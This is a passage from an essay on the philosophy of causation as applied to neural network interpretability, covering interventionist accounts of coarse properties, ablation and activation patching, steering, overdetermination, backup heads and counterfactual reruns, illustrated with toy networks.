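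Condition 4 rules out a subtler mistake. Suppose she keeps h₂ at 0, and writes 1 into h₁ only on runs where the second pair is the same and 0 only on runs where it differs. The output is 0.01 every time, so h₁ again appears irrelevant. Here the command affects the output only through h₁, but it is correlated with h₃ and h₄, which also affect the output.

Millière and Buckner describe ablation as the simplest intervention on a network. It meets all four conditions if the engineer writes directly to the unit and doesn't select the runs in this way. Condition 2 is stricter than necessary. Weslake distinguishes *hard* interventions, which override the usual causes of X, from *soft* ones, which add a further influence, and notes that Woodward accepts both.

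### The second route

Suppose a feature F is the sum of two units' activations, a and b. When a is 2 and b is 1, F is 3. An engineer can change the activations to 1 and 2 without changing F, but she can't change F without changing at least one activation, because the same two numbers always have the same sum.

Baumgartner argues that under Woodward's 2003 definitions, a property like F can't cause anything that its base causes. Suppose a command raises F from 3 to 4. To do this, it must change a or b, the activations that cause the output. If F is a distinct property that merely supervenes on these activations, their causal path to the output doesn't run through F, because supervenience isn't causation. The command therefore affects the output by a route that bypasses F, which violates condition 3. The command is also correlated with another cause of the output, which violates condition 4.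 So no one can intervene on F with respect to the output. Since a cause must be something one can intervene on, F doesn't cause the output. The same reasoning applies to a decision and the brain state on which it supervenes.

Unlike Kim, Baumgartner does not need an exclusion principle. His conclusion follows from Woodward's definition of a cause, together with the claims that physical effects have physical causes and that mental properties supervene on physical ones without being reducible to them.

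The argument also affects neuroscience. Carl Craver proposed that researchers find the components of a mechanism by intervening on its parts and watching the whole, and by intervening on the whole and watching its parts. *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation* (Baumgartner and Casini, 2025) explains that any change to the whole also changes some of the parts directly, so the second, "top-down" method can't consist of interventions in Woodward's sense.

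Leaving a and b out of the model and keeping only F and the output doesn't avoid the problem, because Woodward's four conditions cover all causes of the effect, whether or not the model includes them. If they covered only the variables in the model, a lamp wired to h₁ would count as a cause of the output. Suppose the current in the wire follows h₁ and the lamp follows the current. In a model containing only the current, the lamp and the output, the current has no route to the output except through the lamp, and the output changes whenever h₁ changes the current. Baumgartner uses a case with this structure to show why Woodward can't simply make the definition of an intervention relative to a model.

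### Woodward's amendment

In *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion* (2011), Woodward replied that exclusion arguments rest on mistaken assumptions about what we should hold fixed when we assess a causal claim. His amendment keeps the first two conditions and relaxes the others. A path from I to Y may now go through X or through a variable tied to X by supervenience or definition, and I may be correlated with causes on such a path. In Baumgartner's reconstruction, the definition of a cause changes to match, so that we no longer hold fixed the supervenience base of X or of Y. Woodward maintains that he meant the original definitions this way.

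His main example is cholesterol. On a simplified definition, total cholesterol is the sum of low-density cholesterol, which promotes heart disease, and high-density cholesterol, which helps prevent it. Nobody studying how total cholesterol affects the heart would try to change the total while holding both components fixed. Similarly, a researcher testing whether a medicine cures a disease doesn't try to vary the medicine while keeping its chemistry constant, and doesn't take the impossibility of doing so as evidence that the medicine is useless.

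By the amended test, F causes the output if raising F from 3 to 4 changes the output. The test still rules out some coarse properties. Suppose the output is a + b, and let D be the difference a − b. Going from (2, 1) to (1, 2) changes D from 1 to −1 but leaves the output at 3. Starting from (2, 1), an engineer could also raise D to 2 by writing 3 into the first unit. The output would rise to 4, but F would rise as well. F and D can vary independently, so neither supervenes on the other, and the engineer must still hold F fixed when she tests D. D doesn't pass the test, because changing it with F fixed leaves the output the same.

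### What the amended test can't detect

Baumgartner doubts that the cholesterol example helps non-reductive physicalists. Total cholesterol is just its two components taken together, so if it causes heart disease, it does so because they do. Researchers assume the same about a medicine and its chemistry, so they needn't worry that a second cause is confounding the results. But a non-reductive physicalist holds that a decision is not reducible to its base, and some add that it has causal powers the base lacks. When two properties might each affect an outcome, a careful experimenter holds one fixed while testing the other, and it isn't obvious why she may skip this step just because she can't carry it out.

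Baumgartner's second criticism compares two causal diagrams. In both, an intervention changes a decision and its base in the brain, the base causes some further neural activity, and that activity leads to a movement. Only one diagram also has an arrow from the decision to the further activity. In the other, the decision causes nothing. The diagrams imply different results for only one experiment, changing the decision while holding its base fixed, and that experiment is impossible. No possible data could therefore favor one diagram over the other, yet the amended definition counts the decision as a cause of the further activity whenever that activity changes.

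Baumgartner suggests that this preference could be a claim about the world or a convention for drawing diagrams. The claim would be that a supervening property is never idle when its base has effects we can intervene on in this way. That would need an argument, and he finds none in the literature. If the preference is a convention, the opposite convention of drawing as few arrows as possible would fit the data equally well and would leave the decision idle. Woodward replies that it makes no sense to ask which diagram is true, because on his view every causal difference involves a difference in what we could manipulate. Someone who thinks idle properties are possible has no reason to accept that view, so the amendment won't persuade her.

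We can draw the same two diagrams for F, one with an arrow from F to the next layer and one without it, and every experiment on the network would give the same results under both. So ablation and patching cannot show that F has an influence in addition to that of a and b. Even if we draw the arrow, F can affect the output only through the next layer's values, and the path from there to the output is the same one through which the activations already act.

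Like total cholesterol, F is by definition the sum of its components, here a and b. By Baumgartner's own standard, we needn't hold a and b fixed when we test whether F causes the output. An engineer may say that it does, as long as she means that a and b cause the output through their sum. She can't claim evidence that F has causal powers that a and b together lack, but her work doesn't depend on that claim.

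### Weslake's case against exclusion

Weslake defends the coarse property by allowing variables in the same causal model only if they can be set to every combination of their values. F, a and b break this rule, because F cannot be set to 5 while a and b are both set to 1. So a model cannot contain both a property and a base that guarantees it.

He then restricts conditions 3 and 4 to models containing I, X and Y. The base of X can't appear in any such model, so it never counts as a second route. The lamp still fails the test, because a single model can contain the current, the lamp, the output and h₁, and in that model the correlation between the current and h₁ violates condition 4.

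Weslake's main reason for the change is that we control for other variables to rule out rival causes, and a variable can be a rival only if we can vary it independently. Elliott Sober had made a similar point about probability. To test whether a coarse property raises the probability of an effect while the base stays fixed, we would need to know how probable the effect is when the base is present and the property is absent. That combination can't occur, so this probability is undefined.

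We can always define new variables from old ones. Let c be 2a. We can't change a while holding c fixed, so if causation required that, a would not cause the output either. Since we can define such a variable for any supposed cause, nothing would cause anything. Weslake doesn't claim that his arguments are decisive, but this one is hard to reject for variables related by definition, as F is to a.

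If Weslake is right, the exclusion principle, one of the four claims he showed to be inconsistent, is false. In one model, a and b completely determine the output, and in another, F causes it. On his account, a variable is a cause if it is a cause in at least one accurate model, so a, b and F all cause the output. Dualists can't use this defence, because if a mental event could vary independently of the brain, a single model could include both. In that model, changing the mental event alone would make no difference to a movement for which the brain event was already sufficient.

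#### Internalism and externalism

So far the argument covers only properties that the physical cause of the effect guarantees by itself. Weslake uses *internalism* for the view that mental properties are like this, and *externalism* for the more common view that they also depend on something else, such as the thinker's surroundings.

On an externalist view, a thought and the brain state that moves the arm can appear in the same model, because the thought could change while the brain state stays the same. If we change the thought only by changing the surroundings, the arm moves as before, so the thought seems to have no effect. But another model leaves out the brain state and includes only the thought, the surroundings and the movement. If we hold the surroundings fixed in that model, we can change the thought only by changing the brain, and then the movement may change. The thought is therefore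 a cause, since it only has to make a difference to the movement in one model.

Weslake, who credits Michael Rescorla with identifying the problem, thinks this reasoning proves too much. What a pocket calculator's states mean depends on their physical properties and on how people interpret them. If we change the meaning while holding the interpretation fixed, we must change the physical state, and the display may change. By the same reasoning, meanings would cause what a calculator displays, which Weslake and Rescorla deny. But in other cases this reasoning seems to give the right answer. Striking a match in air lights it, and the presence of air depends on oxygen and on the other gases. Removing the oxygen would stop the match from lighting, while changing only the other gases would not, and we still want to say that the air was a cause. Interventionists have yet to explain why thoughts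 should be treated like the air rather than like the calculator's meanings.

This weakness doesn't affect F, since a and b alone determine their sum, but it does affect the claim that F *encodes* something about the input.

### Ambiguous manipulation

An engineer who may change F without holding a and b fixed still has to choose their new values. Peter Spirtes and Richard Scheines raised this problem in 2004 with the example of total cholesterol. Suppose a patient's total falls by 20 points. The risk of heart disease should go down if the whole fall is in low-density cholesterol, and up if it is all in high-density cholesterol. "Lower the total by 20" describes both changes, so it doesn't determine the effect on the patient. Spirtes and Scheines call such a manipulation *ambiguous*.

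In the example so far, later units responded only to a + b, so it didn't matter how F reached its new value. Now let the output be 2a + b, which is 5 at (2, 1). The table shows five ways of raising F from 3 to 4.

| New activation | Change to (a, b) | Output if it is a + b | Output if it is 2a + b |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | (+1, 0) | 4 | 7 |
| (2.5, 1.5) | (+0.5, +0.5) | 4 | 6.5 |
| (2, 2) | (0, +1) | 4 | 6 |
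| (1, 3) | (−1, +2) | 4 | 5 |
| (0, 4) | (−2, +3) | 4 | 4 |

With equal weights, raising F by 1 always raises the output by 1. With unequal weights, the same change to F can raise the output, leave it alone or lower it. Writing the output in terms of F and the difference D shows why:

2a + b = 1.5F + 0.5D

An increase of 1 in F raises the output by 1.5 if D stays fixed, by 2 if b stays fixed, and by 1 if a stays fixed, so F has no single effect on the output. In general, setting F has a definite effect only if every pair of values with the same sum leads to the same output. Woodward has proposed a condition of this kind, called realisation independence. Weslake objects that it is too strict for causation in general. He argues that it would imply that air doesn't cause matches to light, because adding air by adding only gases other than oxygen has no effect. But even if a causal claim can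 be true when the condition fails, a prediction about what would happen if someone set the feature to a new value must then specify how the feature would reach that value.

Researchers in other fields often have to assume that it doesn't matter how a variable reached its value. Some public health models, for example, predict disease from each simulated person's cholesterol level. As *Modelling multiple disease risk factors for microsimulation studies* (2026) explains, the usual way of adding treatment to such a model assumes that two otherwise identical people with the same cholesterol level have the same future, even if only one of them reached that level by taking statins.

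Another response is to specify how the property is changed. *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models* (2021) requires anyone who replaces a detailed model with a coarser one to supply an *intervention kernel*, which specifies how each coarse intervention is carried out in the detailed model. A coarse model of total cholesterol may predict well if doctors change the total only by prescribing a few diets that affect the two components in similar ways, but the model's errors can be larger if any diet is allowed.

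*Lost in Aggregation* (2026) distinguishes two ways to set a total, and a list of new values doesn't specify which is meant. We can fix each component and cut it off from its usual causes, or we can require only that the components add up to the total and otherwise let them vary with those causes. For F, the first might mean writing (2, 2) on every run. Under the second, the input would still influence how the 4 was divided between the units.

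### Steering, and what to report

Engineers often change a feature by *steering*, which means adding a vector to a layer's activation on each run. To raise F by 1, an engineer can add (0.5, 0.5), which points along F's direction, (1, 1), and takes (2, 1) to (2.5, 1.5). Steering consists entirely of adding numbers to activations, though it is sometimes described as acting on a feature instead of on units. Under Woodward's 2003 definitions, as Baumgartner reads them, steering can't be an intervention on F if F is a distinct property. Under the amended definitions it can be, and it is a soft intervention because the units still respond to the input.

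Steering along F's direction also makes only one of the many changes that would raise F by 1, namely the shortest, which leaves D as it was. Adding (1, 0) or (−1, 2) would raise F by the same amount. An engineer who measures an effect of 1.5 by steering has found what happens when F rises and D doesn't, and can't use this to predict the result if a future input raises F through the first unit alone.

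Steering can also produce values that no input would produce. In the small network, subtracting (0.5, 0.5) from (1, 0) gives (0.5, −0.5), which can't occur on an ordinary run because ReLU never outputs a negative number. The two values sum to 0, and the output is 0 when the second pair is the same. If the feature is the sum of the two units, the engineer has removed the network's encoding of "different", but if it is their inequality, she hasn't, because 0.5 and −0.5 are unequal.

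"We intervened on the feature" therefore has a definite meaning only if a researcher also reports the following:

- how she defines the feature, including the layer, the units, their coefficients and any threshold;
- how she computed the new activation from the old one and, if she used several realisers of the same setting, how often she used each;
- what else she held fixed, and whether the units could still respond to the input;
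- whether other realisers of the same setting gave the same output, and whether any of the values she wrote lie outside the range that inputs produce.

For the two units with output 2a + b, such a report could be short. On every run, the engineer added (0.5, 0.5) to the units, which raised F by 1, left a − b unchanged, and raised the output by 1.5. Adding (1, 0) instead raised the output by 2, and adding (0, 1) raised it by 1.

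## What ablation and patching show about a single run

In most experiments on networks, the engineer overwrites the activation of a component, such as a unit or a layer, without first deciding which feature it carries. The later layers then compute as usual, and the engineer compares the output with that of the unaltered run. Ablation and activation patching take the new value from different sources, and the choice of source can change which runs a component seems to matter on.

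### Three ways to ablate one unit

The small network takes four values, each 0 or 1, so it has 16 possible inputs. Its first hidden unit, h₁, is 1 on the four inputs whose first pair is (1, 0), and 0 on the other twelve. *Zero ablation* writes 0 into the unit. *Mean ablation* writes the unit's average over a set of inputs, which is 0.25 if we use all 16. *Resample ablation* writes the unit's value on another input, drawn at random.

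Zeroing h₁ flips the network's answer on four inputs. With (1, 0, 0, 0), the output falls from 0.01 to 0. With (1, 0, 1, 0), the two values within each pair differ and the output is 0, but zeroing h₁ makes the first pair register as the same, so the output rises to 0.01. The input (1, 0, 1, 1) behaves like the first example, and (1, 0, 0, 1) behaves like the second. On the other twelve inputs, h₁ is already 0, so zeroing it changes nothing.

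Replacing the activation with its mean flips the answer on eight inputs, none of which are among the four above. When the first pair is (1, 0), the sum h₁ + h₂ falls from 1 to 0.25 but stays above zero, so the answer stays the same. When the members of the first pair are the same, the sum rises from 0 to 0.25, and the network treats them as different. For example, the input (0, 0, 0, 0) gives 0.25 − 0.2475 = 0.0025 instead of 0.

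| Value written into h₁ | First pair (1, 0), 4 inputs | First pair (0, 1), 4 inputs | First pair the same, 8 inputs | Answers that flip overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | all flip | none flip | none flip | 25% |
| 0.25, the mean | none flip | none flip | all flip | 50% |
| Value from a random input | flip with 3 donors in 4 | none flip | flip with 1 donor in 4 | about 31% |

So two experiments could both find that "ablating h₁ changes the answer" without changing it on any of the same runs. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, notes that researchers generally don't regard zero ablation as principled unless 0 is a unit's default value. Mean ablation may use a value that never occurs. If the joint activations of two neurons always lie on a circle, for example, their mean is the centre. Resampling uses values that do occur, but the resulting combination may not. Writing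 1 into h₁ on a run with first pair (0, 1) gives the hidden values (1, 1), which no input produces.

Resampling also adds noise, because each donor prompt supplies a different value. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) used 15 donor prompts for each ablation of a language model and found that individual donors had very different effects.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all three methods on one scale. They pair each input with a partner that has the opposite answer. If m is the midpoint between a component's values on the two inputs, and Δ is the partner's value minus the base run's value, then writing v into the component gives a dose of

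λ = 2(m − v)/Δ

A dose of +1 leaves the component's value unchanged, 0 moves it halfway to the partner's value, and −1 replaces it with the partner's value. If we pair the inputs (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 0), zero ablation of h₁ is a dose of −1 on the first input, which is a complete swap, and +1 on the second, which changes nothing. Writing the mean into h₁ instead gives a dose of −0.5 on the first input and +0.5 on the second.

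### Patching in two directions

In activation patching, the engineer picks the donor run on purpose. In Mueller's example, the base prompt is "The manager", which should continue with "is", and the donor prompt is "The managers", which should continue with "are". She measures how far the patch shifts the model from "is" towards "are". Writing x for the base input, x′ for the donor input, a(x′) for the component's value on the donor run and y for the output measure, she calculates

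IE = y(x, with a set to a(x′)) − y(x)

This is called the *indirect effect*, a term from mediation analysis, which measures how much of the effect of changing an input passes through a given intermediate variable. In the small network, with base input (1, 0, 0, 0) and donor input (0, 0, 0, 0), the indirect effect for h₁ is 0 − 0.01 = −0.01.

McGrath and colleagues call the same quantity the component's *total effect*, because the change spreads through everything downstream. They use *direct effect* for the change in the output when the component gets its new value but every other internal variable keeps its value from the base run. The direct effect of h₁ on the output is zero, since h₁ reaches the output only through the second hidden layer. In a language model, a component often has a direct route to the output, because each layer adds its result to a running total that the final step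 uses.

Engineers can patch in either direction. *Noising* tests whether a component was needed for a behaviour by taking a run that shows the behaviour and patching in the component's value from a run that doesn't. *Denoising* patches a value from the run with the behaviour into the run without it, to test whether the component is enough to produce the behaviour, given the rest of the base run. In the small network, h₁ passes both tests for the inputs (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 0). Changing h₁ from 1 to 0 in the first run turns the positive output into 0, and changing it from 0 to 1 in the second restores the output of 0.01.

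### What an average leaves out

Each of these comparisons concerns one input. On the four runs where zeroing h₁ flips the answer, the unit's value of 1 was a cause of that answer. Averaging over all 16 inputs gives a general claim, that zeroing h₁ flips the answer 25% of the time, but on any single run it either flips the answer or doesn't. Zeroing h₂ also flips 25% of the answers, but on a different four inputs, those whose first pair is (0, 1).

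Averaging can even hide the fact that there is an effect. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, express the evidence from a patching study as the difference between the model's average output with the intervention and without it. For h₁ the two averages are equal. Zeroing it changes two answers in one direction and two in the other, so the output is still 0.01 on eight inputs and 0 on eight. To find the 25% of answers that change, an engineer has to compare each run with its own ablated version before averaging, or score each output by whether it is correct.

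Zeroing h₁ flips the answer exactly when the input begins with (1, 0), so the average also depends on what share of the test inputs begin that way.

Zeroing also misses runs where a unit affects the output by being 0. Setting h₁ to 1 flips the answer on the eight inputs whose first two values match. Mueller therefore recommends injecting high activations into inactive components as well as removing active ones. If we permit both 0 and 1, the value of h₁ is a cause of the answer on twelve runs instead of four. If we also permit extreme values, it is a cause on two more, because writing 200 into h₁ flips the answer for the inputs (0, 1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 1).

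### Two causes, each enough

A more serious problem arises when two components could each produce the effect alone. Let a unit B add two inputs but never go above 1:

B = min(1, A₁ + A₂)

When A₁ and A₂ are both 1, so is B. Zeroing either one alone leaves B at 1, but zeroing both takes B to 0. If the engineer tests only one component at a time, she concludes that neither matters. This is overdetermination, as with Kim's two marksmen. Neither input was needed, but it would be odd to say that neither caused B to be 1.

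The Halpern–Pearl definition of an actual cause, applied earlier to a single unit, also covers sets of variables. In its modified version, which Halpern published in 2015, a set of variables with certain values is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

1. The variables had those values, and the outcome occurred.
2. Changing them would have prevented the outcome, possibly with some other variables held at the values they actually had.
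3. No smaller part of the set meets the second condition.

The value of A₁ alone fails condition 2, because B is still 1 if we change A₁ to 0 and hold A₂ at its actual value of 1. Changing both inputs to 0 brings B to 0, and changing either one alone does not, so the pair is the cause and each input is *part of* a cause. Under earlier versions of the definition, each input counts as a cause in its own right. *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* explains that those versions also allowed other variables to be held at values they did not have. If A₂ is held at 0, changing A₁ from 1 to 0 changes B from 1 to 0, and the same is true with the inputs swapped. The difference matters little in practice, since under either version an engineer has to vary both inputs to discover that they affect B.

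*What caused what?* (Albantakis, Marshall and colleagues, 2017) measures how a component's value constrains the next layer by averaging over every state the rest of the network could be in, rather than choosing a single setting. When A₁ is 1, B is 1 whatever A₂ is, whereas across all four combinations of A₁ and A₂, B is 1 in three. So by this measure A₁ constrains B, although zeroing A₁ on this run has no effect.

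Denoising also finds both inputs. In a run where A₁ and A₂ are 0, patching in a 1 for either raises B to 1. The opposite happens if B needs both inputs, as in B = max(0, A₁ + A₂ − 1). Then noising either input lowers B to 0, while denoising either one alone has no effect. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) states the general result that noising recovers complete AND gates but not complete OR gates, and denoising does the reverse. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) attributes the difference to noising starting with every input on and denoising starting with every input off.

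Ablating several components together doesn't fully solve the problem, because their effects can cancel. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) considers two components that engineers can remove together without affecting the output, but not separately, because they push it in opposite directions. In the small network, h₁ and h₃ are such components on the input (1, 0, 1, 0). Zeroing either one alone changes the output from 0 to 0.01. Zeroing both leaves the output at 0, because the two inputs in each pair then register as the same.

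#### Does this happen in language models?

Mueller wrote in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. Redundancy was common, but the contributions of components that promote the same output usually add up, so removing any one of them has a measurable effect. Whether an effect is overdetermined therefore depends on how finely we describe it. If an experimenter sets h₁ and h₂ both to 1, with the second pair the same, the output is 0.02. Zeroing either unit halves the output but doesn't change the answer, so the answer is overdetermined but the exact output isn't. This matters in practice because, as Mueller points out, researchers often measure effects on a continuous scale and then keep only the components whose effects exceed some threshold.

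It is unsettled whether anyone has since found a clear case of overdetermination. *Representation in large language models* (2025) calls overdetermination, or redundancy, ubiquitous in neural networks. But it defines overdetermination as the presence of several independently sufficient causes, and the redundancy Mueller already granted doesn't establish that there are several such causes.

Joint ablations can hint at whether two components overdetermine an output. Removing both does more damage than the two separate removals added together if either component is enough by itself, and less if both are needed. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) reports the second pattern. Its experiments used values from a paired run to replace up to ten components that contribute to overconfident answers in Qwen and Llama models. Replacing all ten had a much larger effect than replacing any one, but clearly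 less than the sum of the separate effects. That pattern doesn't suggest overdetermination, although a pair among the ten could still be redundant.

### A backup that takes over

In *preemption*, one cause produces the effect and a backup would have produced it otherwise, as with Suzy, who broke the window, and Billy, who would have thrown his rock if she hadn't. A network can have such a backup in the form of one extra unit, R, which passes on A₂ only to the extent that A₁ is missing:

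R = ReLU(A₂ − A₁) and B = A₁ + R

When A₁ and A₂ are both 1, R is 0 and B is 1. All of B's value comes from A₁. If the engineer zeroes A₁, R rises to 1 and B stays at 1.

For inputs of 0 and 1, this circuit gives the same B as min(1, A₁ + A₂). An engineer who ablates A₁ and A₂ in every combination but looks only at B therefore can't tell overdetermination from preemption. She has to look at R or hold it fixed. If she freezes R at 0, its value on the intact run, and then zeroes A₁, B falls to 0. The modified Halpern–Pearl definition allows this freezing, so A₁ counts as a cause. A₂ doesn't, because changing it never lowers B while A₁ is 1.

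McGrath and colleagues define a direct effect by the same kind of freezing, with every other internal variable held at its value from the intact run. When a backup exists, the direct effect can reveal a cause that the total effect, measured by ordinary ablation, hides. But it can't be the whole test, because it would make h₁ in the small network look irrelevant. Freezing the second hidden layer blocks h₁'s only route to the output. The Halpern–Pearl definition instead lets us choose *which* variables to freeze.

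Mueller suggests that in cases of preemption, simple ablation finds the primary component and misses the backup. In the circuit above, it misses both, because the backup fully compensates when the primary component is removed. Ablation finds the primary component only if the backup is weaker or slower to respond.

### Self-repair in language models

The best-known backups are in GPT-2 small, an early language model, and were found using a task called indirect object identification, in which the model should continue "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Kevin Wang and colleagues traced this behaviour to a group of attention heads, which move information between positions in the text. Three "name-mover" heads write the correct name to the output.

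*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model's preference for the right name over the wrong one is 2.57 on the scale of its output scores. Ablating all three name-movers lowers it by only 0.28, about 11%, because eight backup heads compensate. Ablating the name-movers and backups at once does 1.9 times as much damage as the separate ablations added together.

McGrath and colleagues found similar behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family, using 1,209 prompts that ask for facts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. When they ablated attention layer 18 on one prompt, layer 20 contributed more to the answer. They named this the *Hydra effect*. Wang and colleagues had suspected that the cause was dropout, a training method that randomly disables parts of a network, but this model was trained without it.

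McGrath and colleagues report that the model restored roughly 70% of the lost output score in the middle layers, where compensation was strongest. This figure combines the effects of later attention layers, which contributed more to the score, and some later layers of another type, called MLPs, which did less to suppress the leading answer. The attention response was larger in early layers, but by layer 23 of 32 nearly all the compensation came from the MLPs. The 70% therefore doesn't measure how much backups alone restore. The paper also reports that a straight-line fit to the direct effect explains 92% of the variance in compensation at layer 23, which is not a measure of how much of the score was restored.

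McGrath and colleagues asked whether the responsible component is the layer that acted in the intact model or the circuit that compensated afterwards, and suggested that Halpern's work might help answer this. It does help when the circuit is a true backup, in which case the layer that acted is the cause. But reduced suppression has a different structure, because a late layer that pushes against the leading answer already acts in the intact run. That layer is more like a brake than a backup like Billy's rock.

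#### Backups or counterweights?

Gong and colleagues treat the GPT-2 backups as dormant. They prove that methods that examine components one at a time in the intact model can't always distinguish a perfectly dormant backup from an irrelevant component. Their own method measures how much each head's ablation effect grows when the three name-movers are removed. It scored 0.94 at ranking the eight known backups above the other heads, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best method that used only the intact model scored 0.67. Removing other sets of three heads whose loss did similar damage gave a score of about 0.40, so the result wasn't a general reaction to damage. They also ran the same test as freezing R, removing the name-movers and freezing the heads their method had picked out at their original outputs. The model's preference for the right name dropped sharply.

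Ahmad and colleagues think that self-repair needs no backup that switches on. They asked four language models whether statements were true, and found one or two neurons in each that carried more than half of the effect on the verdict. They then changed those neurons by degrees and measured the contribution of later components. Between doses of +1 and −1, the contribution followed a straight line:

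contribution = own + γλ

Here γ is a fixed number for each component. A component with a negative γ is called a *counterweight* because its contribution rises as the signal from the main neurons falls. Of 81 components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed the same law, and all seven were counterweights.

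A straight line is compatible with preemption. In the circuit above, with A₂ at 1, R equals 1 − A₁ for every value of A₁ between 0 and 1, so it rises in a straight line as A₁ falls. Yet R contributes nothing on the intact run. A counterweight, unlike a preempted backup, already opposes the effect before anyone intervenes. Ahmad and colleagues report this opposition for their main examples. One component in the Gemma model contributed −2.1 to the correct verdict on intact runs and +3.9 at the strongest dose. Other heads may still be dormant, since own and γ can cancel at a dose of +1 and the lines fit imperfectly. Depending on the model, the lines accounted for 65% to 91% of the variation at intermediate doses not used in the fit.

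The word "self-repair" therefore covers at least two causal structures. An engineer who knows only that the output persisted after an ablation can't tell whether the intact run contained a backup cause or an opposing one.

### Chains of causes

One event can depend on a second, and the second on a third, without the first depending on the third. Mueller illustrates this with an example from Hall. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, so she ducks, and because she ducks she survives. But she would also have survived if the boulder had never moved, so her survival doesn't depend on the boulder.

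The small network has the same structure. On the run with input (1, 0, 0, 0), h₁ is 1 because the first pair is (1, 0) rather than (0, 1), and the output is positive because h₁ is 1 rather than 0. But the first pair being (1, 0) rather than (0, 1) doesn't make the output positive. Changing the pair to (0, 1) turns h₁ off but also turns h₂ on, so the output is 0.01 either way.

The failure disappears if we treat h₁ and h₂ as one component, because the first pair can affect the output only through the two together. Changing the first pair from (1, 0) to (0, 1) changes the joint value of h₁ and h₂ in the same way, but that doesn't affect the output, so the second link is missing. Mueller calls such a component a *causal bottleneck* and sees no reason to expect many of them among the single neurons and attention heads that researchers would like to interpret. An engineer who has shown that one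 component affects a second, and that the second affects the output, should still test whether the first affects the output.

Requiring every component to affect the output can also exclude components that explain how a feature arises. An earlier analysis of Pythia 70M, a small language model, had found a feature that helps it continue numbered lists, but nothing that explained how the feature arose. Mueller repeated the search with the feature's own activation as the effect and found features in the first layer that detect particular numbers, others in the next that respond to sequences of numbers, and then some that respond to *increasing* sequences. The earlier analysis had missed these because it kept only components with a large enough effect on the final output.

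### Rerunning the same prompt

Joshi and colleagues argue that interpretability researchers often claim more than their experiments support. They use Judea Pearl's ladder of causal questions, whose three rungs concern what correlates with what, what happens when someone intervenes, and what would have happened in a past case if something had been different. They place ablation and patching on the second rung, where the methods support claims about how an edit changes a model's behaviour, on average, over a set of prompts. Claims about what the model would have output on the same prompt belong on the third rung and, they say, remain "largely unverifiable without controlled supervision".

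Their example is a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". Would it have answered "Rome" if its fifth layer had held the activation it has for "The Colosseum is in"? Pearl's recipe for such a question has three steps:

1. Use what happened to infer the background conditions of the case.
2. Change the variable in question.
3. Work out the result with the background conditions held fixed.

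Joshi and colleagues say that patching performs only the second step and lacks the structural model that the other two require.

The first step, inferring the background conditions, is hard when the subject is a person. If a patient took a drug and recovered, nobody can observe everything about her that affected the outcome or treat her again from the same starting point. For a deterministic network with fixed weights, there is almost nothing to infer. McGrath and colleagues treat the prompt as the only background condition, since every activation follows from it. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) likewise notes that the input and the intervention together determine the activations and the output. *Representation in large language models* says that being able to run a model repeatedly on the same input is in effect having a time machine. The structural model is also available, because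 it consists of the network's own equations and weights. An engineer who reruns the Eiffel Tower prompt with the Colosseum activation has therefore carried out all three steps.

Joshi and colleagues draw the line between the second and third rungs in the wrong place for this kind of question. Zeroing h₁ on the input (1, 0, 0, 0) shows what the output would have been on that input, without any averaging. If the model picks its words at random, the engineer also has to record the random numbers and reuse them. Some hardware also adds small variations, which she would have to control or show to be harmless.

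Much of their warning still holds. A rerun shows what would have happened on one prompt, but doesn't guarantee what will happen on the next. It shows that a component made a difference, but not that it is *the* mechanism, because other components may do the same. Joshi and colleagues are also right that a counterfactual is incomplete until someone specifies what else stays fixed. With A₁ set to 0, B is 1 if R is allowed to respond and 0 if it isn't, and both answers are correct. A rerun also can't answer a question such as "What if the model had represented honesty less strongly?" until the engineer has decided which activation values would count as a weaker representation of honesty.

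In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues applied their ladder to 186 claims from 50 papers and found that about half could be read as stronger than the method supported. Language models classified the claims, with human oversight. Some of these stronger claims used phrases such as "the circuit", which imply that there is only one. Rerunning prompts would not justify that implication, because a single successful intervention doesn't rule out alternatives.

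### An exact copy

A rerun reproduces every number from the original run, which also limits what it can show. Suppose the engineer runs the small network on (1, 0, 0, 0) and patches in the first two hidden units' activation from a donor run, whose input was (1, 0, 1, 0) and whose output was 0. The two units had the values (1, 0) on both runs, so the patch changes nothing and the output is still 0.01. McGrath and colleagues derive their formulas using a simple form of this fact, that setting an activation to the value it would have had anyway leaves the output unchanged.

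Later layers respond only to the values they receive, so a patch that leaves those values unchanged can't change the output. If a patch does alter them, the new values are enough to explain any change in the output. No patch can therefore produce a result that depends on which particular activation was present rather than on its value. The same is true of ablation, which also works by writing in a value.

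If replacing an activation with an exact duplicate leaves the output unchanged, the original activation may still have caused the output in the original run. Similarly, an exact duplicate of a paperweight would make the same dent in clay, but the original paperweight still made the original dent. The replacement shows only that the dent's shape didn't depend on which paperweight fell. Davidson could accept this, since he held that particular events are causes and denied that they act in virtue of anything.

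A particular activation happens only once, and the original run is over by the time an engineer intervenes. Her rerun contains new particular activations with the same values, and it produces a new output. The network's equations give the same result whenever the input, weights and intervention are the same, so she infers that the intervention would have changed the original output too. Her evidence about the original run therefore comes from other runs and from the equations they share with it.

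Patching can't settle whether particular causes depend on laws, as generalists hold, or are more basic than laws, as singularists hold, because both views predict the same output for every patch. It can more easily separate the effects of an exact value from those of a coarse property, because patching in the values (0, 1) from a donor run changes the exact value but keeps the inequality.

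## When a coarse property counts as a cause: causal abstraction and its tests

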